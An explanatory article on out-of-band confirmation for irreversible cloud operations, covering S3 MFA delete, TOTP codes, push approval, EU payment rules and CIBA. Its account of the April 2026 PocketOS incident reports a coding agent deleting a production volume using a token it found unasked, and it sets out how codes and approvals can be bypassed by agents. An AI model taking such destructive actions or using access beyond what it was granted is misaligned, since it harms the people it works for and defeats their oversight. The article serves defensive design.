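# Out-of-band human confirmation for irreversible operations, from MFA delete to AI agents

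## What makes a confirmation out-of-band

Some computer systems require out-of-band confirmation before an operation that nobody can undo, such as erasing every copy of a database. The system holds the command until consent arrives from outside the session that issued it, such as through a code that a person reads off a small device, a tap on a phone, or a colleague's approval. The practice is older than AI agents, which are language models that issue commands and call services on a user's behalf. But agents test it in a new way because they can read a prompt and answer it faster than anyone can object. Supporters of out-of-band confirmation argue that no other kind is still meaningful when an agent gives the commands. Others would rather make deletion reversible, so that a mistaken command does little harm.

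The operator is the person or program that issues an operation. The service carries out the operation and determines whether anyone has confirmed it. The approver is the person whose consent the service requests. An administrator who deletes a disk and then types in a code from her own phone is both operator and approver. When an AI agent deletes the disk, the operator is software, and the approver, if there is one, is a human who may not be available.

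An irreversible operation is one that nobody can undo once it has run. Most operations are recoverable, but the same command can be either, depending on how the service handles it. In April 2026, customers of Railway, a cloud platform that hosts applications and databases, had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a storage volume (roughly, a disk in the cloud) if they had deleted it from the web dashboard. If a program sent the same deletion through Railway's API, the interface other software uses to give the platform commands, it ran at once "with no way to undo it", as Abdelwahab wrote for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A Railway employee told a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April the same thing in a support thread, Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026).

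A common safeguard for irreversible operations is the typed-name prompt, which displays the name of the resource to be deleted and requires the operator to type it before the delete button works. This helps people because typing takes a few seconds, and somebody who meant to delete the test copy may notice that the name on the screen belongs to the live one. But a program that can read the prompt can copy the name into the reply, and the service receives the same input it would from a careful person. The typed-name prompt is an in-band confirmation because the reply comes through the same session that issued the operation and requires nothing the operator lacks.

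An out-of-band confirmation must come through a separate channel, and the operator must not be able to complete it alone. A text message travels by a separate channel, but if the phone copies its messages to the laptop where an agent runs and the agent can read them, the agent can complete the confirmation itself, which makes it in-band. Whether a method is out-of-band therefore depends on what the particular operator can access.

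Out-of-band confirmations come in three main forms. The first is a device code, or one-time code, a short number that is shown on a device or delivered in a message and is valid only once or briefly. Amazon's storage service S3 has a setting called MFA delete that requires such a code before permanently deleting a stored version of a file. The second is phone approval, or push approval, in which the service sends a request to an app on the approver's phone for them to accept or refuse. The third, multi-party approval, brings in a second person by requiring a set number of named people to consent before the operation runs.

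### The narrower definition in the US standard

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an official definition that is stricter than the one above. It appears in SP 800-63B, NIST's rules for proving identity online, now in their fourth revision (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, *Digital Identity Guidelines*, 2025). The chapter *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* defines an out-of-band authenticator as a physical device that the checking system can address individually and reach securely over an independent "secondary channel". The person logging in must possess and control the device. The checking system generates a random secret of at least six digits, which the person either reads on the device and enters in the login session, or reads in the login session and enters on the device. The system accepts the secret only once, and only within ten minutes.

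NIST's definition excludes several things that count as out-of-band in the wider sense. A device or app that generates one-time codes from a stored key belongs to a separate class, because it doesn't need a second channel to the checking system. A colleague's phone would not qualify either, since the device must belong to the person logging in. NIST bars email but still allows text messages and phone calls, with restrictions.

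NIST also stopped accepting the simplest kind of phone approval, in which the person compares a number on two screens and taps to approve. Attackers had learned to send repeated requests until the phone's owner accepted one to make them stop, and people approved without comparing the numbers. NIST now requires the person to transfer the secret from one channel to the other. Choosing the right number from a short list does not qualify, because the person could guess.

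One condition in the standard bears directly on AI agents, although NIST wrote it for logins in general. The secondary channel may end on the same device as the primary one, as long as the device does not leak information from one to the other "without the claimant's participation" (the claimant is the person logging in). This is easy to satisfy on an ordinary laptop with one human at the keyboard, but hard when an agent can read the laptop's files, windows and notifications.

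The difference in purpose matters more than any of these details. NIST's rules establish who is at the other end of a session, but not whether that person wants a particular disk deleted an hour later. A service can comply fully with the standard at login and then execute any command the session sends.

### What a confirmation can show

Depending on its form, a confirmation may show that a device was present, that a particular person agreed, or that the person agreed to this exact operation. Every method that follows is judged by these three grades, listed here from weakest to strongest. It is easy to mistake evidence that a device was present for evidence that a person agreed to the exact operation.

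Suppose an agent tells its user that it needs a code to clear out an old test disk. The user reads six digits off the device, and the agent sends them to the service with a request to delete the production disk. The valid code gives the service good evidence that somebody had the device at hand and read it, but no evidence of what the user thought the code was for. NIST likewise classes both one-time codes and out-of-band authentication as not phishing-resistant, meaning that a person can be tricked into giving the secret to the wrong party.

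A phone approval can show that a particular person accepted something, if the phone requires a fingerprint or PIN that only its owner can supply. To show that the person accepted *this* deletion, the approval must be bound, meaning it is valid only for the exact operation it names. The approver must also see that operation named on a trusted display, a screen that the operator cannot alter or imitate. Even a bound approval doesn't show that the approver read it, and NIST's experience with number-matching suggests that people often do not.

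### The PocketOS deletion, April 2026

The incident that brought this subject to general attention involved no confirmation of any grade. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, used the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 and kept the company's data on Railway. The agent was the operator, Railway was the service, and there was no approver.

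*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane's long post on X, describes how an agent deleted a Railway volume although nobody had asked it to delete anything. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system where mistakes should do no harm, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting the volume. To do this it used an API token, a string of characters that lets software prove its authority, which it found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for every operation in the API, including deleting volumes. The agent sent one request containing the token and the volume's identifier, and by Crane's account the volume was gone in nine seconds.

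The volume held the live database. Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, so deleting it deleted them too, and the newest copy Crane could access was three months old. The next morning, rental businesses had no record of the customers who came to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

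Railway does not dispute the main facts. Abdelwahab confirmed that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it on a production volume, and that the API carried out the request as it would have for an automated deployment script. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation or environment. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the option was not obvious when creating one. When some readers blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*.

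Much of the coverage dwelt on a text the agent wrote afterwards, when Crane asked it to explain itself. The agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed the deletion would affect staging only. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and from the conversation in front of it. Futurism adds that Crane's own story relies heavily on the agent's diagnosis. The "confession" is therefore weak evidence of why the agent acted, though better evidence of what its instructions were. Most retellings miss that the rule it quoted forbids only destructive commands in *git*, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command. Crane maintains that the agent also violated PocketOS's own project rules, and he may well be right. Still, no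 written instruction stopped the request, and Railway's API required only a valid key.

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026, the date Live Science gives, though accounts differ. In a post that describes the day of writing as a Saturday, Crane wrote that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon" and called 23 April the day before the incident. Cape Argus (2026) dates the post to 25 April. Rentier Digital gives the date of the deletion as "Friday, April 25", but 25 April 2026 was a Saturday.

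How much data came back is less clear. In his first post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that he had restored the three-month-old backup, that large gaps remained, and that Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the restoration as "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was back "with all their data". However, Techzine reported that the data of the past few months could not be fully recovered, and the summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which the organisation labels as AI-generated, reports significant data loss. Both seem to describe the situation on the Saturday, before Crane's announcement.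 Everything, or nearly everything, probably came back, although the claim of completeness comes from Railway, which has an interest in it.

Accounts also differ on how quickly the data was recovered. Rentier Digital says it was back after 48 hours. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) says Railway restored it in about an hour, which must be the length of the repair itself, since Crane was still waiting after 30 hours.

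PocketOS got its data back from off-site disaster backups that Railway maintains for its own purposes, so the deletion was, strictly, recoverable. But Crane could not undo it himself, and for more than a day Railway could not tell him whether anyone could. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to deletions through the API.

Crane listed changes that he thought vendors should make before connecting agents to systems like this one. The first was that destructive operations must require a confirmation "that cannot be auto-completed by an agent". He gave examples: "Type the volume name. Out-of-band approval. SMS. Email. Anything."

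The demand is a good one, but the first example, typing the volume's name, doesn't meet it. The agent's request already carried the volume's identifier, and the agent could probably have looked up the name with the same token. A Hacker News commenter, in a thread on Brian Lovin's site, found the complaint odd for a simpler reason: "It's an API. Where would you type DELETE to confirm?" An API could refuse the first request and require a second that repeats the name, but a program would send the second as readily as the first. At most, having to look up the name might have led the agent to discover that the volume belonged to production. That would have helped an agent that was merely mistaken, as this one seems to have been, but it wouldn't have stopped one that went ahead regardless.

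SMS and email are less clear-cut. Either would have required a person to act before the agent could delete the volume, as long as the agent could not read the messages. If it had access to Crane's inbox, it could have fetched an emailed code the way it fetched the token.

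## The case for a device code, as in Amazon's MFA delete

An agent may be able to read an emailed code, but it cannot read six digits that appear only on the screen of a device in somebody's pocket. Passwords leak, tokens are left in forgotten files, and people type commands in haste, but none of this should be enough to destroy data permanently. Before a service carries out an irreversible operation, it should therefore require evidence that somebody has a particular device at hand at that moment, which a stolen file cannot provide.

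The request for a code also interrupts the operator. *Configuring MFA delete*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lists this added friction as a benefit, along with proof of "physical possession" of a device. When an agent is simply mistaken, the friction may help more than the code itself. If Railway had required a code in April 2026, the PocketOS agent would have had to ask Crane for one, and he would probably have wondered why a fix in staging needed it.

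### Code Spaces, 2014

The danger long predates AI agents. In June 2014, Code Spaces, which hosted other people's source code on Amazon's cloud, lost most of its data and then its business in half a day. *Code Spaces destroyed in wake of extortion demand* (Dissent, 2014) reproduces the notice the company posted for its customers.

On 17 June somebody flooded the company's servers with traffic. This happened often and the staff normally coped, but this time an intruder had also got into the company's Amazon control panel. He had left messages there with a Hotmail address, and when the staff wrote to it, he demanded a large fee to end the flood. He had no keys to the machines themselves. The staff changed the panel's passwords to shut him out, but he had already created spare logins, and when he noticed, he began deleting things. Over 12 hours he removed every disk snapshot, every S3 bucket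 (a container for stored files), every machine image and some of the live disks. The company also lost most of its backups, including those it called offsite. It could not pay for the repairs and refunds, and it closed.

Code Spaces did not explain how the intruder got in, but one of Dissent's readers guessed that the company had not used two-factor login. A second factor at login might have kept him out. But once he was inside and had created spare logins, only a check on the deletions themselves could have stopped him. Supporters of device codes want that kind of check.

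Amazon probably offered such a check at the time, since its sample request for MFA delete is dated October 2009. MFA delete would have saved only part of the data, because it protects files in S3, and the snapshots, images and disks that Code Spaces lost belong to a different Amazon service.

### Versioned storage and the two guarded operations

An object in S3 is a file stored in a bucket under a name, called its key. By default, deleting an object removes it, and uploading a new file under the same key replaces the old one. If the owner turns on versioning, S3 keeps every version of every object, each with its own version ID.

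An ordinary deletion then removes no data. S3 adds a delete marker, a placeholder with its own version ID, and the object disappears from view while its old versions stay in the bucket. One example request in AWS's *DeleteObjects* deletes the marker, after which the object reappears. S3 erases data permanently only when a request includes both the key and the ID of the version to erase.

Versioning protects against most hasty commands, because a person or an agent who deletes the invoices by name only hides them. It doesn't help against an operator who deletes by version ID or first suspends versioning. MFA delete covers both cases by requiring a code before S3 permanently deletes an object version or changes the bucket's versioning state. Other operations work as before, so ordinary users with permission to delete can still add delete markers without a code.

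In a bucket with MFA delete enabled, only someone with a device code can delete anything by version ID. Removing a delete marker means specifying its version ID, so undoing an ordinary deletion that way presumably requires a code too, though copying the old version back into place should not.

### Switching it on, and the request that follows

Only the root user, the identity created with an AWS account that has complete access to it, can switch on MFA delete. The AWS web console has no button for this, so the owner has to send the command from a terminal or a program. AWS's *How do I turn on MFA delete for my Amazon S3 bucket?* gives the steps. The owner creates an access key for the root user (a pair of strings that let software act as root), registers an authentication device for the root user, and stores the key in the configuration of AWS's command-line tool. She then sends one command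 that turns on versioning and MFA delete together, with a current code from the device attached. The tool prints nothing if the command works. After that, she checks the bucket's settings and deletes the root key, because a key with that much power shouldn't stay on a disk.

From then on, each guarded request needs an extra header named x-amz-mfa, which holds the device's serial number, a space, and the six digits on its screen. AWS's *Deleting an object from an MFA delete-enabled bucket* gives a sample request that erases one version of a picture called my-image.jpg, with the header value "20899872 301749". An authenticator app has no serial number, so the owner uses the identifier that AWS gave the app at registration. AWS requires an encrypted connection for these requests because anybody who saw the code in transit could use it first.

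If the header is missing, S3 refuses with the message "Mfa Authentication must be used for this request". It sends the same refusal when anyone other than the root user tries to delete a version. AWS states on its security blog that an ordinary user's credentials will not work for this, even with a code. An agent running on an ordinary user's keys therefore cannot erase a version in such a bucket, even if someone gives it a valid code.

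Much of the safety of MFA delete comes from withholding a permission from nearly everyone, which is a separate safeguard and complicates the case for the code. The code itself matters only when the operator has obtained root keys. That does happen, through theft or carelessness, and the six-digit code is then the only remaining protection for the data.

The operator also sends the code as part of the request, and S3 never contacts the person with the device. That person gives the code to the operator, who briefly has a valid code and can choose which request to attach it to.

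### How the device computes the code

The device needs no connection to Amazon. The device and the checking system each have a clock and a copy of a random secret, K, so both can compute the same six digits. The usual method is a public standard, RFC 6238, set out in *TOTP* (M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues, 2011). It builds on *HOTP* (M'Raihi, Bellare and colleagues, 2005), which uses a counter instead of a clock.

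The calculation has two lines:

T = ⌊(t − T₀) / X⌋

code = Truncate(HMAC-SHA-1(K, T))

Here t is the time in seconds since the start of 1970, T₀ is the time both sides start counting from (normally 0), and X is the time step, normally 30 seconds. The brackets mean rounding down. T is 1 at 59 seconds and 2 from 60 seconds until second 90, so the device shows the same code for half a minute.

HMAC-SHA-1 scrambles a message with a key and returns 20 bytes, which look random to anyone without the key. Because 20 bytes are too many to type conveniently, the Truncate step shortens them. Truncate reads the last four bits of the final byte as a number from 0 to 15, takes the four bytes starting at that position, drops the top bit, and keeps the last six decimal digits of the result. In the 2005 worked example by M'Raihi and colleagues, the final byte is 5a in hexadecimal. Its last four bits are a,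 or 10, and the four bytes from position 10 are 50 ef 7f 19. In decimal, that is 1,357,872,921, so the code is 872921.

Watching old codes doesn't help an attacker to predict the next one, according to the analysis in the 2005 standard, so the best attack is to guess. The chance that guessing succeeds is close to

s × v / 10^d

where d is the number of digits, v the number of guesses, and s the number of different codes the service would accept at that moment. The 2011 standard recommends allowing for at most one step of delay, which means accepting the current code and the one before it, so s is 2. A single guess at six digits then has a chance of 2 in 1,000,000, or one in 500,000.

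Those odds are good enough against a person typing guesses. But a program making ten guesses a second would have about an even chance of success within ten hours, so the service has to limit attempts. One scheme in the 2005 standard makes the server wait five seconds after the first wrong code, ten after the second, fifteen after the third, and so on. This allows about 185 guesses in a day, with roughly a one in 2,700 chance that one is right. Against MFA delete, the guesser would also need the root keys.

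Under both standards, an attacker does better to obtain a real code and use it quickly than to guess one. M'Raihi and colleagues require the checking system to refuse a code it has already accepted, but warn that a third party who sees a code before its owner sends it can use it within the time step.

### Hardware tokens and apps

Anyone who has K can compute every future code. The practical difference between a hardware token and an authenticator app is how hard it is to extract K.

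A hardware token is a sealed gadget with a small screen. The maker puts the secret in, and the owner can't read it back. The 2011 standard permits tamper-resistant storage for the secret but doesn't require it. To set up a phone app, which AWS calls a virtual device, the owner copies the secret into it, usually by scanning a QR code or typing in a string of characters. She can also copy it to a second phone, or save the string in a password manager or text file on her laptop. Every copy produces the same codes, and any competent programmer or current coding agent needs only a few minutes to write a program that computes them.

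S3 receives six digits whether the code comes from a hardware token or an app. AWS describes the code as proof of physical possession, which is close to the truth for a hardware token. A code from an app proves only that somebody or something has the secret key K. If K is in a file on the machine where an agent works, the confirmation is in-band, even though the owner may still think it depends on her phone.

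Wasabi (2025), a storage company that copies S3's interface so that the same software works with both, supports the x-amz-mfa header but accepts only virtual MFA devices.

Authenticator apps are free, and a second copy of the secret protects against a lost phone. The secret in a hardware token is lost with the token. AWS will reset a root user's device for someone who has access to the email address and phone number on the account. This lets an owner recover from a lost token, but it also lets an attacker with the same access get around the device. A better token therefore won't help an owner who leaves the email address and phone number unprotected.

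### One code, a thousand deletions

The code is calculated only from K, the secret key, and T, the time step. It doesn't depend on the bucket name, the version IDs or the kind of operation, so a code that a user reads out for a test disk can also authorize deleting a production disk.

Suppose a company has given an agent root keys, despite advice not to, so that it can delete 40 old test files from a bucket with MFA delete. The agent lists the versions, prepares a request and asks its user for a code. S3's bulk operation, DeleteObjects, accepts up to 1,000 keys in one request, each with a version ID, under a single x-amz-mfa header. If the agent has matched the wrong name pattern, its list might contain 960 customer invoices as well as the 40 test files. The user reads out the six digits on her token, and S3 verifies them against K and T and erases all 1,000 versions.

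She may not notice afterwards either. DeleteObjects has a quiet mode in which the response lists only failed deletions, so if every deletion succeeds, it doesn't show what S3 deleted.

A defender of MFA delete could reply that the limit at least contains the damage, since a misused code can delete only 1,000 versions. The limit does slow an honest operator. Erasing a million versions takes 1,000 requests, and if S3 accepts each code only once, the operator needs 1,000 codes at 30 seconds each, or more than eight hours of reading numbers aloud.

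A dishonest operator who has the root keys and one fresh code can turn MFA delete off, because the command that turns it on and off needs only one code. The operator can then delete everything else without any codes. AWS was right to require a code for this setting, because otherwise the root keys alone would be enough to remove the protection. But the six digits don't show what they authorize, so the user who reads them out cannot tell whether she is approving the deletion of a test file or turning off MFA delete for that bucket.

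### What it costs to run

Only the root user can operate MFA delete, but AWS strongly recommends against using root for everyday tasks. An owner who follows the set-up instructions deletes the root key when she has finished. The console can't erase versions in these buckets, so she has to create a new key each time she wants to erase something. That key is then in a configuration file on somebody's computer for a while, and the PocketOS agent found its token in an unattended file of this kind. Some companies give the root password to one employee and the device to another, so that a deletion requires two people.

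The second cost is storage for old versions. Most owners of versioned buckets don't want to keep every version for ever, and S3 offers lifecycle rules that erase versions automatically after a set number of days. According to AWS's *How S3 Lifecycle interacts with other bucket configurations*, buckets with MFA delete can't have these rules. The owner therefore pays to store every version until the root user erases it with a code. The security company Rhino Security Labs called versioning with MFA delete perhaps the most important defence against ransomware in S3, but "potentially very expensive".

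AWS doesn't explain the conflict, but a likely reason is that S3 carries out lifecycle rules internally, so there is no outside request to attach a code to. An operator who could add a rule could also use it to empty the bucket. Tenable's *The Urgent Threat of Ransomware to S3 Buckets Due to Misconfigurations* lists this among the ways an attacker can destroy data, so the restriction that annoys owners also closes a way around the code. Another method on the list is to destroy the key that encrypts the files, which makes them useless while every version remains in place. MFA delete doesn't prevent this, because destroying a key is not one of the two operations it guards.

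The third drawback is fairly new and affects larger companies most. They usually split their work across many AWS accounts, called member accounts, under one organisation. Each used to come with its own root user, whose password gave full access to the account and could be lost. AWS (2024) introduced a way to remove these credentials and manage root access centrally. New member accounts now have no root credentials by default, and AWS recommends removing them from older ones.

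This is sensible, but it removes the only identity that can use MFA delete. Instead of logging in as root, central administrators can perform a short list of privileged tasks on a member account, such as removing a faulty access policy that has locked everyone out of a bucket. AWS limits each session to one task and 15 minutes. The list does not include switching on MFA delete or erasing a version from a bucket that has it.

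A company that wants MFA delete in a member account must therefore restore the account's root credentials. A central administrator first allows password recovery for the account, and whoever can read its root email then resets the password. The owner then registers a device, creates keys and goes through the set-up as before. AWS recommends deleting the root credentials again afterwards. If the company does so, nobody can supply a code for that bucket until somebody repeats the recovery, which makes its old versions very hard to destroy, by accident or on purpose. Some owners might like that, but the protection would come from making confirmation impossible, so it is hard to attribute it to the code.

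### How many use it

No good adoption figure exists for MFA delete alone, and the closest numbers come from companies that sell cloud security. Zscaler's *2022 Cloud (In)Security Report* (2022) found that 59.4% of organisations did not apply basic ransomware controls for cloud storage "like MFA Delete and versioning". That figure combines the two, and versioning is much easier to adopt, so many of the remaining 40% may have only versioning.

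*Cloud storage vulnerable to ransomware attacks* from BetaNews reports that the company Dig found versioning on only 31% of S3 buckets. MFA delete requires versioning, so at most 31% of the buckets in that sample could have had it, and the true share is surely far lower.

Tenable's 2021 study supports the same conclusion. Tenable looked for identities that an attacker could plausibly take over, for instance because their keys were months old, and then use to hold an account's files to ransom. In every environment Tenable sampled, at least one such identity could reach 90% or more of the buckets in some account with no effective protection to stop it. The protections the study covered were MFA delete, versioning and Object Lock, an S3 setting that forbids deletion for a fixed period.

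The drawbacks above are a likelier explanation for this than a lack of encouragement. Amazon includes MFA delete in its ransomware guidance, AWS's *Secure storage*. Plerion's *Ensure MFA Delete is enabled on S3 buckets* notes that version 3.0.0 of the CIS benchmark for AWS, a widely used security checklist, also recommends it.

### A code for each session

Amazon also offers a lighter option called MFA-protected API access. The user enters a code once and receives temporary credentials, and a bucket's owner can write a policy that refuses any request made without credentials obtained this way. This does not require root, and it can cover any operation on the bucket, including reading. AWS describes using it even for people from other companies' accounts. It is much easier to use than MFA delete. Even so, Zscaler found that 84.1% of organisations gave powerful users administrative rights without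 enforcing a second factor.

AWS recommends MFA delete to prevent accidental deletion and MFA-protected access to control access to sensitive files. With MFA-protected access, the proof that somebody has the device is tied to the credentials. Suppose a developer enters a code at nine in the morning and starts a coding agent in the same terminal window. The agent signs its requests with the temporary credentials already there. If it deletes something at eleven, the request carries valid proof that somebody had the device, but the developer gave that proof two hours earlier, intending to do something else. Shortening the session gives only limited protection, because a program can send thousands of requests in a minute.

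An API token like the one the PocketOS agent found is the extreme form of the same arrangement, because a person consents only once, when creating it.

The two designs can look identical to a developer who moves a bucket from Amazon to Wasabi, because he can keep the same software and the same setting, under the same name. Wasabi accepts the x-amz-mfa header as S3 does, but doesn't require it if the credentials that sign the request were themselves "authenticated with MFA". If the developer logged in with a code that morning, an agent using his credentials can permanently delete a version without asking him for another code.

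## The case for a phone approval that names the operation

Supporters of phone approval think the one fact that matters is which request the user is releasing, and a device code doesn't tell her. The damage an agent can do depends on which disk it deletes, in which environment and with which backups. Evidence that someone had a device at hand is of little use if she doesn't know what she is confirming. A phone screen has room to describe the operation. If the service displays "delete volume prod-db and its 14 backups" and waits for a tap, the user can judge the deletion, and her tap approves only that one.

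The argument is strongest when the agent is honest but wrong, as the PocketOS agent seems to have been. If Railway had required a device code, the agent would probably have told Crane it needed one to delete a staging volume, and he would have had only that explanation to rely on. A message Railway composed from its own records would have included the word "production", whatever the agent had guessed.

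A tap on a phone confirms a specific operation only if the approval is bound to that operation and the screen is a trusted display. Most phone approvals in use have neither property, because companies built them to check logins.

### Plain push approval and the Uber breach

*Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a login with plain push approval in three steps. The user enters a username and password. The login system then signals an app on the user's phone, which shows a notification. The user opens the notification and accepts it, and the login goes through.

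The tap carries no information from the login page, so a mistaken tap approves the login just as a deliberate one does. Anyone who has the password can trigger the notification hundreds of times in a short period. According to CISA, the phone's owner usually ends up accepting by accident, to make the notifications stop, or because she mistakes one for her own login.

In September 2022, an attacker repeatedly tried to log in to an Uber contractor's account. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), he had probably bought the password on the dark web after malware infected the contractor's personal device. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, which kept the attacker out until the contractor accepted one. From that account he reached several other employees' accounts and gained wider permissions in tools such as G-Suite and Slack. He posted a message to the whole company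 and changed a network setting so that some internal sites displayed a graphic image. He also downloaded internal Slack messages and viewed or took data from a tool that Uber's finance team used for invoices. Uber found no sign that he had entered the systems that run its apps or the databases that hold customers' card numbers and trip histories.

This attack favours the attacker because each refusal delays him only a few seconds and he needs only one acceptance. An agent could put its user in the contractor's position without any malicious intent. Programs commonly repeat failed requests, so if a service rejects a deletion because nobody has approved it, an agent may keep resending it, and the user would get a new notification each time. The evidence on approval fatigue, discussed further on, covers how often people give in.

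CISA advises companies to investigate refused requests. A request reaches the phone only after somebody has entered the right password, so a refusal could mean that someone other than the user has it. Likewise, if a user refuses a deletion she never asked for, somebody should find out why the agent attempted it.

### Number matching

The usual fix is number matching, in which the login page displays a number that the phone's owner must type into the app to approve the login. CISA gives two reasons why this stops the Uber attack. The owner can't approve a stranger's login, even if she wants to, because she can't see the number on the stranger's login page. And each attempt produces a new number, so sending more requests doesn't help the attacker. CISA still treats number matching as an interim measure for organisations that can't yet adopt phishing-resistant login methods.

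Microsoft now applies number matching to every push notification from its Authenticator app, and users cannot opt out. However, servers without the right updates still show a plain choice between approving and denying. A user who signs in to a Microsoft app such as Outlook on the phone that runs Authenticator can also approve or deny without typing the number. Microsoft sees no added risk in this because the prompt appears only on the device that started the login. That reasoning is sound when a person holds the phone, but weaker if an agent can operate the phone's apps, since one program could then both start the login and approve it.

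Number matching has a larger weakness when the operator is an agent. Suppose an agent opens a login page for a cloud account and the page displays 47. The agent tells its user to enter 47 on her phone. She does, and the agent now has a session in which it can delete anything her account has permission to delete. The number correctly tied her phone to that login, but no one told her about prod-db, and the agent may not yet have planned to touch it when she entered the number.

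Administrators can set Microsoft's notification to show the name of the application requesting approval and a location based on the login's IP address. This helps against a stranger in another country. But an agent on the user's own laptop logs in from her location to the application she expects, so both details look right.

### The European rule for payments

Banks met this problem before cloud services did, because a thief who controls a customer's computer can wait for a valid login and then alter the payment. The European Union's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires each confirmation to apply to a single payment, a rule called dynamic linking. The European Commission included the rule because remote electronic payments carry a higher risk of fraud.

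Article 5, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, sets four requirements:

- The bank or other payment provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code must be specific to that amount and that payee.
- The code that the provider accepts must correspond to the amount and payee the payer agreed to.
- Any change to either one must invalidate the code.

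The Commission left the technique open and mentioned one-time passwords and digital signatures as possibilities. One way to comply would be to extend the calculation behind an ordinary one-time code, which uses only the secret K and the time step T:

code = Truncate(HMAC-SHA-1(K, T, amount, payee))

Suppose a customer agrees to send 40 euros to her landlord. Her device computes the code from the amount and the recipient, but malware on her laptop changes the payment to 4,000 euros for somebody else. The bank computes the code for the payment it received, gets a different result, and refuses. An S3 MFA delete code doesn't depend on what is being deleted, so the same digits could authorize deleting 40 test files or 960 invoices.

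The article also requires the provider to protect the authenticity and integrity of what the payer sees, from the moment the provider generates the code until the payer uses it. In effect, this requires a trusted display. Because many customers order and confirm payments on the same phone, the regulation also requires the parts of the check to be independent, so that breaking one does not break the others.

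The rule for batch payments would translate well to storage. If a payer consents to several payments at once, the code must be specific to the total amount and to the payees. A similar rule for S3 would tie the code to the number of versions and to their names. If a user had agreed to delete 40 test files but the request covered 1,000, she would see 1,000 on her screen, and a code for 40 would fail.

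Payments are easier than deletions in one respect, because a payer can learn nearly everything she needs to know about what she will lose from the amount and the payee. Crane would have learned very little from the identifier of a Railway volume, and he would not have learned that the backups were inside it. A rule for deletions would have to specify other fields, such as the resource's ordinary name, its environment, the backups that would be deleted with it, and whether any copy will survive. Dynamic linking also cannot protect a payer who is deceived about the payee's identity, since the code for a payment to a fraudster is valid if she agreed to pay him.

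### One deletion, from the agent's call to the token

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is a standard way for a program to get a person's consent on a separate device. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines it for the OpenID Foundation, an industry body that maintains login standards. RFC 9126, which some blogs cite as CIBA, is a different standard, for pushed authorization requests.

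CIBA has two main roles besides the user. The client is the program that requests the user's consent. The provider is the system that can identify the user, reach her phone, and issue tokens. Suppose a company has placed a client between its coding agent and its cloud service, and the agent calls a tool to delete volume prod-db and its 14 backups.

1. The client holds the call and sends a request to the provider over an encrypted connection. It proves its own identity and supplies a scope, which is the kind of access it wants, here permission to delete volumes. It identifies the user by exactly one hint, such as an email address. It can add a short message for the phone, called the binding message, and propose a time limit.

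2. The provider checks the request and replies at once with a long random identifier for it, a lifetime in seconds, and usually the shortest interval at which the client may ask for news. In the specification's example the lifetime is 120 seconds and the interval two. If the reply gives no interval, the client must wait five seconds between attempts.

3. The provider contacts the user's phone, checks that the right person is using it, and asks for a decision. It does not go through the browser or terminal where the agent is working.

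4. Meanwhile the client asks the provider for the result, quoting the identifier, and receives the answer "authorization_pending". If it asks too often, the provider can reply "slow_down", and the client must add at least five seconds to its interval. A client can also register to have the provider notify it or send the tokens directly.

5. If the user accepts, the provider returns an access token, and the identifier stops working. The client passes the token to the cloud service with the deletion, and the service erases the volume and its backups.

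If she refuses, the client receives "access_denied" and has no token to pass on. CIBA never treats a lack of response as approval, so if she does nothing for 120 seconds, the client receives "expired_token" and must send a new request.

A client can easily start again, though, and the specification sets no limit on how many new requests it may make. The specification's defence against unwanted notifications is an optional user code, a secret that the user gives the client with each request. The client must not store the code, but if the user types it into a conversation with an agent, the agent has it and could send it again. Fernandez and colleagues also suggest that clients that already have a secure session with the user should typically not use the code, and a company would probably decide that this applies to its agent's client.

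The token's scope is a more serious problem. If the scope is permission to delete volumes, the user's tap on "prod-db" produces a token that may work on any volume until it expires. The token in the specification's example lasts 120 seconds, long enough for a program to delete other volumes, and comes with a refresh token, which a client can normally exchange for further access tokens. CIBA alone therefore gives evidence that a particular person agreed, which is the middle grade of confirmation. To reach the highest grade, the provider has to record the exact volume in the token and the service has to check it. The specification allows extensions that add fields to the request, so a company can choose to build this.

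### Who writes the text on the phone

In CIBA, the client writes the binding message. Fernandez and colleagues meant it to work roughly like number matching, with both devices showing a short random code (their example is "W4SCT") so that the user can tell they belong to the same transaction. They recommend keeping the message relatively short and using plain characters, since some devices have small screens, and the provider can reject a message it finds unsuitable.

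Others have since used this field for a description. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity scheme, makes the binding message mandatory in its CIBA profile and defines it as a human-readable statement of purpose. Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents*, a post from a company that sells login software, applies CIBA to an agent that trades shares. In its sample code, a client function builds the user's question from a property of the tool call. Auth0 argues that even a compromised agent cannot carry out a sensitive action without explicit human approval. That is true, but the approval is only as reliable as the sentence the person read, which comes from the agent's side.

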